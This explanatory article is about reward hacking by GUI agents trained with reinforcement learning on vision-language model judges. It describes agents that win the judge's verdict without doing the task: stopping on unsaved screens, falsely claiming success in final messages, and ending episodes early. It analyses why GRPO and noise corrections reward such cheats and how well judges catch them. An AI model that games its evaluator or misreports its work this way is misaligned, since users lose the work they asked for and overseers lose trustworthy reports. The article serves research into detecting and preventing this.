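# Reward hacking of model judges by GUI agents during reinforcement learning

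## How a GUI agent is trained on a model's verdict, and how it can cheat

A graphical user interface (GUI) agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI model that carries out tasks on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. For many tasks, the score comes from a second AI model, called the judge. The judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. It receives a record of the attempt and outputs a verdict on whether the agent did the task.

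The training algorithm receives the judge's verdict but no information from the device itself, so it reinforces any behaviour that earns a favourable verdict, whether or not the task was done. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores go along with good work. Hard optimisation then pushes the model towards behaviour that was rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores mean little. The survey reserves the term reward hacking for cases where the score rises while the real objective suffers. A looser definition suits GUI agents better, in which reward hacking means learning behaviour that raises the reward without raising real task success. This also covers an agent whose verdicts improve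 greatly while its real task success stays the same.

### One training step, from task to update

A phone agent might be asked to set an alarm for 7:30 that repeats on weekdays. The agent being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action based on the instruction and what has happened so far. One attempt, from the start state until the agent stops or runs out of steps, is an episode, or rollout. At each step the phone supplies a screenshot, the policy writes a little reasoning and picks an action, such as a tap at certain coordinates, and the phone responds. The trajectory is the record of the episode's screenshots, reasoning and actions. Setting the alarm might take eight steps. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 steps for GUI tasks, typically with a single reward of 1 or 0 at the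 end and no earlier signal of which steps helped.

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the cycle for an agent that trains on live websites. The policy makes several attempts at the same task. When an attempt ends, the judge (GPT-4.1 by default) receives the instruction, the agent's final answer, recent screenshots, and the history of actions with the browser's text feedback on them. The attempt earns a positive reward only if the judge passes it and the agent followed the required output format. Repeated format errors earn a negative reward, and all other outcomes earn zero.

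Yang and colleagues then update the policy with a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each episode against the others on the same task. The score is essentially the episode's reward minus the group's average, scaled by the spread. Suppose the policy tries the alarm task eight times and the judge passes three attempts. Those three score above the average, so the update makes their actions more likely and the actions in the other five less likely. Because one verdict covers a whole episode, a pointless detour in a passed attempt gets the same credit as the tap on Save. If the judge passes all eight or none, the rewards are identical and the policy can't learn from comparing them, so Yang and colleagues discard the group. Their training used about 54,000 episodes on some 2,200 tasks.

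The judge's input varies between projects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), it gets the instruction and the final screenshot. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Web Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues usually added the list of actions rather than earlier screenshots, which had not helped in early trials. The judge in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) gets the last five screenshots. These choices affect cheating because a judge cannot assess evidence it never receives. *GSAR* (2026), which concerns phone agents, says judges may be inaccurate because of limited context and limited model capacity. However, in *SeekJudge* (2026), Wan, Zhang and colleagues found that verdicts got worse as more screenshots from the same trajectory were included in one input, even when the decisive screenshot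 was always among them.

A developer who could easily inspect the device would have little need for a judge. For the alarm, a short program can open the clock app's database on an emulated phone and look for the right entry. A program like this, which tests the real state of a device or application, is called a checker. But someone has to write a checker for every task, which *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) calls infeasible for a varied task set. Wan and colleagues list three problems with rule-based checking. A rule cannot enumerate every valid way of meeting a goal, such as drawing a picture. It needs a dedicated parser for each application, which stops working when the application changes version. Its stored answer also becomes outdated when a live website changes. A judge needs only the instruction and the record, so the same judge can score an alarm, a hotel search and a slide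 deck. *Weblica* (2026) uses GPT-4o as a judge because many web tasks are too open-ended for a program to check, and reports 88% agreement with human evaluations. Using a judge can also be affordable. A typical run by Yang and colleagues made 43,200 calls to the judge, which cost about $545.

### Winning the verdict without doing the task

Hu and colleagues distinguish the state of the digital environment from what the agent observes of it. The state includes application memory, files, databases and other things that may never appear on the screen, so a screenshot shows only part of it. A checker tests the state itself, whereas a judge has to infer it from screenshots. Every cheat below exploits the difference between the state and what the screenshots show.

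In an honest success, the agent opens the clock app, adds an alarm, enters 7:30, selects Monday to Friday, taps Save and stops at the list of alarms. The judge passes the episode and the checker finds the alarm. In an honest failure, the agent takes the same steps but misses Friday. The checker rejects the result, but the judge may not notice the mistake. A false acceptance occurs when the judge passes a failed episode. A false success occurs when the agent declares a failed task done, regardless of the judge's verdict. *OSReward* (2026), a study of models that judge computer-use agents, identifies false success as the sharpest failure it found.

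One way for the agent to exploit a judge's weak spots is to leave a screen that looks finished. The agent enters 7:30, selects the five weekdays and stops on the editing screen without tapping Save, so the database holds no new alarm. The last screenshot still shows the right time and days, and a judge that concentrates on those will pass the attempt.

The agent can also cheat by falsely reporting success. For example, it might save a one-off alarm, or never open the clock app, and then write in its final message that the alarm is set for 7:30 from Monday to Friday. A judge that reads the final message or the agent's reasoning may treat this claim as evidence. Showing the judge only the final screenshot prevents this, but the judge can still pass an attempt where the screen shows the correct settings and the agent never saved them.

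The agent can also stop early. It saves an alarm for 7:30, lands on the alarm list and ends the episode before setting the repeat the user asked for. Nothing on the screen is misleading and the agent need not claim anything, but the judge accepts the incomplete alarm. Stopping early may even earn passes more reliably than finishing the task, since fewer steps leave fewer chances to go wrong. An agent can also combine cheats, for example by stopping on the unsaved screen and writing that it has finished.

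"Cheating" here describes how an episode gets a passing verdict and implies nothing about intent. A single trajectory can't reveal it, because a policy that failed to tap Save once produces the same screenshots as a policy that has learned to skip that step. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) runs into this difficulty with agents that report on fictional orders and deliveries. It measures the gap between an agent's score and its true progress, but both exploits and honest failures can open such a gap. In one comparison, the honest failure's report overstates its own accuracy, while the exploit's report is literally true but leaves required orders out of its scope, so a monitor that reads only the reports has little evidence to tell them apart. An unsaved alarm is reward hacking rather than a slip if training made it more frequent because the judge kept passing it.

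### Early history

The unsaved alarm resembles a well-known case from 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human judgement. A person compared two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one, a reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the predictions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its manipulator in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp to the people watching the clips. The developers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth.

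*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) reports that when people supplied comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys. According to the paper, the agent meets different situations as its policy changes, so a reward model trained only on the early ones captures only part of the true reward. The paper's remedy was to keep collecting human comparisons throughout training.

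Researchers adapted the method to GUI agents by replacing the human with a model. Pan and colleagues prompted models to judge web and phone episodes, found 74% to 93% agreement with the benchmarks' own tests or with human judges, and used the verdicts to select episodes for an agent to imitate. DigiRL (2024), a phone agent, was instead trained by reinforcement learning from a model's verdicts. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also used reinforcement learning, but its judge read the HTML of the final page and the list of past actions instead of screenshots. The judge passed an episode if it gave YES a higher probability than NO, and it was right about 80% of the time.

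The training still worked. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks with its own success tests, an agent built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 20.6% of tasks after imitation learning and 42.4% after reinforcement learning. An agent can evidently learn real skills from a judge that is wrong one time in five, so the judge's error rate alone is not enough to predict whether a policy will exploit it.

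### Random error, fixed bias and reward hacking

The effect of a judge's errors depends on whether they are related to what the agent did. Random errors are not. For example, the judge may occasionally misread a digit and fail a correctly set alarm or pass an incorrect one. No behavior earns more of these mistaken passes than any other, so training has no particular behavior to reinforce, and the errors mostly add noise to the reward.

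A judge has a fixed bias when its errors depend on some feature of the trajectory. For example, a judge may pass every unsaved alarm as long as the right time and days are on the screen, a bias it had before training began. If 4% of episodes end on that unsaved screen, the bias adds four percentage points to the pass rate, and it will keep adding four as long as the policy's behavior doesn't change.

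Reward hacking begins when the 4% starts to grow. The update treats a pass for an unsaved screen like a pass for a saved alarm, so both become more common. Later in training, the unsaved screen might account for 30% of episodes. The judge still has the same weak spot, but the policy now triggers it more often, so the judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy on the episodes the policy now produces.

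*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* instead models judge errors as noise in a yes-or-no signal and corrects the rewards for that noise before the update. Across three desktop benchmarks, the corrected rewards beat the raw ones by 5.1 percentage points on average. But treating errors as noise makes most sense when the error rates stay constant. Reward hacking changes them, so a correction that suits the early policy may be badly wrong for the later one.

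### Judged pass rate, checked pass rate and unconfirmed gain

A developer needs a second verdict on the same episodes to see whether the policy is moving towards a weak spot in the judge. The judged pass rate, J, is the share of episodes that the training judge accepts. The checked pass rate, G, is the share of the same episodes that an independent checker accepts. The unconfirmed gain is the rise in J during training minus the rise in G.

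Suppose the judge accepts 40 of 100 episodes early in training and the checker accepts 35. Late in training, the judge accepts 75 and the checker accepts 45. J has risen by 35 points and G by 10, leaving an unconfirmed gain of 25 points. Here is that run between two other invented runs.

| Run | J, early to late | G, early to late | Unconfirmed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 40% to 75% | 35% to 70% | 0 points |
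| Some learning, more cheating | 40% to 75% | 35% to 45% | 25 points |
| Cheating displaces the skill | 40% to 75% | 35% to 20% | 50 points |

A developer who plots only J gets the same curve three times. In each run the policy has become better at producing episodes that the judge accepts, and J measures nothing else. Yang and colleagues met a real case when they tried Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, as the judge. The training reward climbed higher than it did with their other judges, while success in evaluation came out substantially lower. Anyone choosing a judge by the training curve would have picked the worst one. (The evaluation used a separate benchmark, so the distance between those two curves is not an unconfirmed gain in the strict sense.)

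Comparing the rises in J and G, and not just their final values, excludes the leniency that the judge had from the start. At any moment, J minus G equals the share of episodes that are false acceptances minus the share that are wrongful rejections, which the judge fails and the checker passes. In the 25-point run, the early gap of 5 points might come from 8 false acceptances and 3 wrongful rejections per hundred episodes, and the late gap of 30 from 32 and 2. Constant leniency cannot produce such growth while real success is rising. If a judge passes one failure in ten, whatever the failure looks like, false acceptances shrink from 6.5% of episodes to 3% as G climbs from 35% to 70%, because fewer failures remain.

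An unconfirmed gain can have causes other than cheating. The judge may simply have stopped rejecting some successful episodes. If an agent sets the alarm properly and then returns to the home screen, a judge that sees only the last screenshot has no evidence of the alarm. If the agent learns to stop on the alarm list instead, J rises and G stays the same, with no harm to the user. The checker can also be wrong. An agent that creates five separate alarms, one for each weekday, has arguably met the request, but a checker that looks for a single repeating entry will fail it. Wan and colleagues ran a judge built on OpenAI's Codex over about 1,000 trajectories, and it disagreed with the rule-based checks on 71. People who reviewed those 71 blind agreed with the judge more often than with the rules. Before calling a gap cheating, someone has to read the episodes behind it and count how many end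 on an unsaved screen, an unsupported claim or an early stop.

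## What the mathematics says about judge errors

### One false acceptance in a group of eight

The score that GRPO gives each episode, known as the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of episode i, m is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The further an advantage is from zero, the stronger its push on the policy.

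Suppose the policy tries to set the weekday alarm eight times and fails every time. The judge rejects seven attempts and accepts the eighth, which ended on the unsaved editing screen. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so m = 0.125 and σ = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33. The unsaved alarm gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ +2.65, and the other seven get −0.125 / 0.33 ≈ −0.38 each. (Some software computes the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

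A real success would also have earned +2.65 if it had been the only accepted attempt of the eight. If the judge had caught the cheat, all eight rewards would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. The judge's one mistake instead trains the policy strongly to leave alarms unsaved. The update also discourages the seven rejected attempts equally, including any that tapped Save and only missed Friday. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including false acceptances.

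An accepted episode's advantage shrinks as more of its group passes. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted episode gets an advantage of √((1 − q) / q), a formula that *CoVerRL* (2026) derives for pass-or-fail rewards. If the judge accepts four honest successes and the unsaved alarm in a group of eight, q is 5/8 and the cheat gets only +0.77.

### When a cheat earns more than an honest try

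The worked group shows what one lucky cheat earns. Whether cheating spreads depends on what it earns on average, compared with trying honestly.

Suppose an honest try succeeds 20% of the time, and the judge classifies both successes and failures correctly 90% of the time. It correctly accepts 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of honest tries and mistakenly accepts another 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, so 26% pass. Now suppose the agent cheats by stopping at the unsaved screen, and the judge accepts that screen half the time. Even though the judge catches half of all cheats, a cheat passes 50% of the time, almost twice as often as an honest try.

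The general condition uses two error rates. Let e₋ be the chance that the judge accepts an ordinary failure, and e₊ the chance that it rejects a success. Let D = 1 − e₊ − e₋, which is the gap between the acceptance rates for successes and for failures (here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). If an honest try succeeds with probability p, it passes with probability e₋ + D × p. A cheat that passes with probability c pays when

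c > e₋ + D × p

If the judge's errors are random, it accepts cheats at the same rate as other failures (c = e₋), and cheating earns less reward on average than an honest attempt, provided that D and p are above zero. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that under random errors, the sign of D determines what GRPO learns. When D is above zero, noise slows learning but does not change the final result, and when D is below zero, the policy gets steadily worse. In training runs on Python tasks with artificial noise, learning changed direction at D = 0, as predicted. Reward hacking can occur even when D is high, because c is a separate quantity that a test on ordinary failures does not measure.

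The condition also explains why hard tasks favour cheating. In the table, the judge and the cheat stay the same, and only the honest success rate changes.

| Honest tries that succeed | Honest tries that pass | Cheats that pass | Groups of eight honest tries with no accepted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 50% | 69% |
| 20% | 26% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| 80% | 74% | 50% | under 1% |

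Cheating is rewarded more on average than honest tries until honest tries succeed half the time. When only 5% of honest tries succeed, most groups also contain no accepted honest success, so an accepted cheat often gets an advantage close to the maximum (last column). Experiments on text models agree with this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw policies exploit their judges only on hard problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports more hacking on harder tasks for most of the models it tested, although it evaluated finished models rather than training them.

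A judge can be so lenient that cheating gains little. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. If ordinary failures pass about 90% of the time, cheating can raise the pass rate by only about 10 percentage points. But D is then at most about 0.1, so the agent also learns little of the real skill from the reward.

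### How a cheat spreads, and how honest skill can outrun it

If a group of n episodes contains k cheats and honest tries pass at rate h, then before dividing by σ, a cheat's expected advantage is (n − k)/n × (c − h), and an honest try's is −k/n × (c − h). *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives the same expressions for a model that can bluff. With two cheats in a group of eight and the pass rates above, each cheat gets +0.18 on average and each honest try gets −0.06.

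Dividing by σ changes the size of these pushes but not which behaviour gains. Compare one cheat and one honest try in the same group. Their scores differ only when one passes and the other fails. Whichever of them passes, the total number of passes is the same, so σ is too. The behaviour that passes more often therefore comes out ahead. (In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, different correct answers could earn different amounts, and there the division does move the threshold.)

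A cheat grows slowly while it is rare, because few groups contain one. In the simplest model, the policy chooses only between cheating and trying honestly, and the share of cheats, x, grows at a rate proportional to the square of x(1 − x). Cheating therefore grows several hundred times more slowly at 1% of episodes than at 50%. A developer could see almost no cheating for most of a run and then see it spread rapidly, with no change in the judge.

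Meanwhile, honest skill may improve. If honest success rises from 20% to above 50% while honest attempts are still common, the inequality reverses and training starts to suppress the cheat. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of race between honesty and cheating on small language models. In one task, the model had to say whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward with no check, so the model could always earn it by bluffing on a buggy function. To earn a reward for answering "buggy", the model also had to supply an input that made the function fail. The prediction was that honesty survives if the honest answer has the higher expected reward at the start.

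They tested it in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and a choice between answering a maths problem and saying "I don't know". No run that started above the threshold collapsed, which they define as ending with 20% honest answers or fewer. Some runs that started just below it recovered. On the logic puzzles, all four runs with the reward for honesty set 5% below the threshold drifted towards bluffing, then returned to between 68% and 85% honesty. Four control runs rewarded honest answers at random, at a rate equal to the model's starting success rate, and all four collapsed. The initial rewards were the same on average, so the difference came from rewarding improvement.

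Runs slightly above the threshold often became less honest before they recovered. Rewarding the answer "correct" on working functions, where it is right, also made it more common on buggy functions. A GUI agent may have a similar problem with its closing message, since "the alarm is set" is the right report after every success.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

The reward correction in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, by Sumyk and Kosovan, starts from the judge's two error rates. Let r* be the true result of an episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let v be the judge's verdict, also 1 or 0. The average verdict is 1 − e₊ on successes and e₋ on failures. One expression covers both:

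average of v = e₋ + D × r*

Solving for r* suggests the corrected reward

r̂ = (v − e₋) / D

The corrected reward is unbiased because replacing v with its average gives (e₋ + D × r* − e₋) / D, which equals r*. This holds as long as D is above zero and the error rates are accurate, although the corrected reward is still wrong on individual episodes.

If both of the judge's error rates are 10%, a pass gives a reward of (1 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 1.125 and a rejection gives (0 − 0.1) / 0.8 = −0.125. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a real success and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 for an ordinary failure.

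*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) adapted the method from research on classifiers trained with mislabelled data. The corrected reward varies more than the true one, and the paper's upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/D². That factor is about 1.6 for a judge with D = 0.8 and 25 for one with D = 0.2.

Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each of macOS, Windows and Linux, 7,560 in total. They set aside a third of the tasks to measure the judge's error rates against known outcomes and used the rest for training, along with tasks from three existing collections. The judge was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, and the agent was UI-TARS. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. They tried a single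 agent for all three systems and a separate agent for each. The table gives success rates on three separate benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, single agent | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected reward, single agent | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdicts, separate agents | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
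| Corrected reward, separate agents | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction helped in all six comparisons. The average gain over raw verdicts was 5.1 percentage points with separate agents and 1.6 with a single agent. The paper gives one success rate per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The cause of the gains is also uncertain. The correction gives every accepted episode one value and every rejected episode another, just as the raw verdict does. PPO's learned prediction can absorb most of a constant shift in reward, and dividing by D mainly makes the updates larger. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such rescaling does not affect methods of this kind in expectation. A control run with raw verdicts and a higher learning rate would have helped show whether the correction did more than enlarge the updates.

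### Why the correction does not remove the incentive to cheat

The proof assumes that every failed episode has the same chance of passing. Cheats break this assumption because the judge accepts them more often than other failures. In the running example, honest tries receive an average corrected reward of (0.26 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.2, which equals their success rate. Cheats receive (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.5, although their success rate is zero. The correction therefore increases cheats' advantage over honest tries from 0.24 to 0.30.

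The proof also assumes that error rates stay constant during training. They can change even if the judge doesn't, for example if cheating grows from 2% to 60% of episodes while honest attempts continue to succeed 20% of the time.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Judged pass rate (J) | 26.5% | 40.4% |
| Checked pass rate (G) | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of failures that the judge accepts | 11.0% | 36.1% |
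| Success rate implied by the corrected reward | 20.6% | 38.0% |

The correction is nearly right at the start, but by the end the corrected success rate is almost five times the agent's actual rate. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that as the agent improves, it may visit different screens, and the judge's error rates may change.

Error rates have moved this far in controlled experiments with text models. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a scorer that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, the scorer was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the model had learned to produce near misses. Error rates can also rise when the judge is a model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the criteria that a judge newly marks as met in medical answers as training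 proceeds. With a weak judge, about 39% of these judgments were wrong at first, and the share rose by about 25 percentage points. With a stronger judge, the share did not trend upward.

Measuring the error rates again late in the run would correct the estimated success rate, but training would still favour cheating. With e₋ updated to 36.1%, the corrected reward implies the correct overall success rate of 8%, but honest tries earn −0.19 on average and cheats earn +0.26. Removing this incentive would require a separate error rate for episodes that end on an unsaved screen, and a developer who could reliably identify those episodes could simply reject them.

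The errors may not be independent either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) observes that four earlier treatments of scoring noise assume independence. If a clock app hides its Save button, for example, the judge may make the same mistake on several of the eight attempts.

### Why a constant correction cancels under GRPO

This correction has no effect under standard GRPO. Subtracting e₋ from every reward lowers the group's average by the same amount, so each episode's distance from the average stays the same. Dividing every reward by D scales those distances and σ equally, so their ratio doesn't change. In the group of eight, one corrected reward is 1.125 and the other seven are −0.125. Their average is 0.031 and their standard deviation is 0.413, so the accepted cheat gets (1.125 − 0.031) / 0.413 ≈ +2.65, the same as before.

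El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, identify this cancellation and replace σ with an estimate of the spread of the true rewards. They tested the change on school maths problems, with two existing reward models as judges. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. They also ran the plain correction with the usual division by the standard deviation. By their own algebra, this should have matched the uncorrected runs, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with the first judge and rose by 0.8 with the second. They take the fall as evidence that the plain correction is harmful. The discrepancy more likely reflects variation between runs, and it is large enough to cast doubt on gains of under 3 points.

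A developer can also drop the division by σ, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The correction then still has an effect, but if the error rates are the same for every task, it acts like a higher learning rate. Gupta and Joshi report that neither of the two main approaches to noise correction has been tested against false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger.

### Incentives to stop early or run on

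The reward formula can also influence when an agent stops. Sumyk and Kosovan multiply the final reward by γᵀ, where T is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a pass receives 95% of the full reward after 5 steps and 86% after 15. If the judge accepts the unsaved screen as readily as the finished alarm, the policy gets a higher reward by skipping the last steps.

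Extra work benefits the agent only if it raises the chance of passing enough to offset the discount. Suppose the agent could stop now and pass half the time, or spend ten more steps finishing the task. If the reward is the judge's raw verdict, those steps increase its expected return only if they raise the chance of passing above 55.3%. When the judge barely distinguishes a finished task from a plausible screen, finishing may not raise the chance that much. The agent then lacks an incentive to finish, mostly because of the judge, and the discount makes the problem worse.

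The corrected reward adds an incentive for an agent that expects rejection to continue until it runs out of steps. A raw rejection is worth zero whenever it comes, but a corrected rejection is worth −0.125, and discounting shrinks that penalty to −0.119 after 5 steps and −0.076 after 50. If the chance of passing is a and will not improve, the expected reward is γᵀ × (a − e₋) / D, so the agent does better by stopping early when a is above e₋ and by continuing when it is below. With e₋ at 10%, an agent with a 50% chance of fooling the judge should stop immediately, whereas one with a 5% chance should continue.

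GRPO can create similar incentives without a discount. The multi-turn formula that Yang and colleagues start from averages over the turns in each episode, so each turn counts more in a short episode. In the group of eight, an accepted episode of 8 turns contributes +0.33 per turn, and one of 20 turns contributes +0.13. For rejected episodes, the figures are −0.05 and −0.02. Each turn is therefore reinforced more when an accepted episode is short and penalized less when a rejected one is long. Dr. GRPO also removes this length averaging.

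### Formal definitions and over-optimisation

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved that any agent can be misled without some assumption about how the reward is corrupted. Wang, Liu and Li describe this as a no-free-lunch theorem. The noise correction avoids this problem only by assuming fixed error rates.

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Skalse and colleagues proposed this definition in 2022, and it is given here as stated in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). The judge in the running example meets it, because a policy that only tries honestly has a judged pass rate of 26% and a checked pass rate of 20%, while one that only cheats has 50% and 0%. But the definition requires only that two such policies exist, and training may never move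 from the honest policy to the cheating one.

Moya and colleagues work out when training does make such a move, assuming a fixed scorer that never rejects a correct answer. The share of answers that are correct then equals the share accepted multiplied by the fraction of acceptances that are genuine, so real performance falls when the genuine fraction shrinks by a larger factor than the accepted share grows. In the run in the table above, the accepted share rose from 26.5% to 40.4%, but the genuine fraction fell from 67% to 18%. Accepted real successes dropped from 17.6% of all episodes to 7.2%.

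In the mathematical analysis, two forces also affect the growth of false acceptances. The first is self-reinforcement, since the more common false acceptances become, the more they shape the next update. The second is spillover from honest learning, which can help or hurt. For example, an agent that learns to enter the right time and days is closer to a real success, but it is also closer to producing a screen that looks convincing even though the settings haven't been saved.

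The balance between these effects can change during a run, so real success may rise while cheats are rare and then fall once they spread. Researchers call this over-optimisation, where the policy keeps improving its score on a proxy after the proxy stops tracking the goal. Gao and colleagues derived scaling laws for it in 2023, but for reward models that give continuous scores. Gupta and Joshi say the field's largest gap is the lack of a comparable theory for exploitable pass-or-fail errors under GRPO.

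J alone cannot distinguish learning from cheating, and Moya and colleagues prove that the rest of the training record cannot either. Training uses only the judge's verdicts, so the same verdicts produce the same rewards, updates and logs whether all accepted episodes are real successes or some are cheats.

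## Tests of judges on recorded episodes

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how often a judge accepts ordinary failures (e₋) and how often it rejects successes (e₊). The usual method is to collect finished episodes, have people decide which ones succeeded, and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. Researchers can also alter one part of a recording, such as the agent's written reasoning, and see whether the verdict changes. This test comes closer to measuring c, the chance that a particular cheat passes.

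### Episodes with known outcomes

*OSReward* (July 2026) compares 27 judges on 1,019 episodes from websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. The researchers wrote about 1,500 task instructions and kept about 800 after colleagues checked them for ambiguous or impossible requests. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks. An automatic filter removed runs spoiled by crashes or blocked websites, which left 1,128 episodes.

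Three annotators independently labelled each episode after reading all its screenshots, actions and reasoning. They agreed unanimously on 75% of the episodes. Senior reviewers settled the rest in pairs and discarded 109 episodes with quality problems. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures, and the labelling took about 800 hours. When a task asked a question, the annotators failed any episode in which the agent guessed or answered from memory instead of finding the answer on the screen, even if the answer was right. A judge that accepts such an episode is therefore counted as wrong.

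Each judge received the task, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The prompt included the same rule about answers and a warning that the history might contain false claims of success. The table shows seven of the 27 judges. The hard set is a subset of 284 episodes, drawn mostly from those on which the annotators had disagreed.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures accepted |
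|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 66.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 30.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 93.8% | 19.8% | 79.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.8% | 40.1% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on the full set, at 89.7%. The gap between its acceptance rates for successes and failures, D, was 0.80 on the full set and 0.40 on the hard set. Qwen3-VL-30B had a D of 0.003 on the hard set, so it accepted failures there almost as often as successes. Yang and colleagues had tried Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge in training, where the reward climbed while real success lagged. In this test, it accepted 40% of all failures and 92% of those in the hard set.

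On average, the 27 judges got 52% of the hard set right, and the best got 69.7%. A judge that rejected every episode would also score 69.7%, because the researchers deliberately filled about 70% of the hard set with failures. Hard-set rates therefore describe a judge's errors on failures whose records read like finished tasks, rather than its errors on ordinary episodes. Training a policy on a judge's verdicts can encourage more of these failures.

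### Unfinished work that judges accept

Wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges in *OSReward*, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The set contains more failures than successes, but if judges erred equally often on both, the ratio would be only 1.3 to one.

In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. This fits the cheat in which the agent stops early, but it doesn't show that early stops pass more often than other failures, since unfinished tasks may be the most common failures in the set. The paper also calls this the most common error of every judge, but its own figures rule that out for GPT-5.2, which wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures of any kind.

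Judges of web agents had shown the same leniency a year earlier. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 web episodes and tested 12 judges on them. Every judge had a precision below 70%, meaning that more than 30% of the episodes it would have rewarded were failures.

Several of the errors resemble the cheats in the alarm example. One task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent stopped after adding the right box to the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another episode, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the episode. Nobody had trained these agents against the judge, so they could not have learned that such endings pass.

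Some newer judges do better on the same episodes. One is WebJudge, which selects the most relevant screenshots before deciding. Wan and colleagues list a precision of 82.0% for it when it runs on o4-mini, but it accepts only 47.8% of real successes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that WebJudge accepted at least 22% of failures on a different set of web episodes. The judge from an earlier project, WebVoyager, accepted at least 45%, although a version of it had agreed with people on 85.3% of verdicts in its original test. Unlike WebJudge, WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer, which might explain part of the difference, but the two also run on different models.

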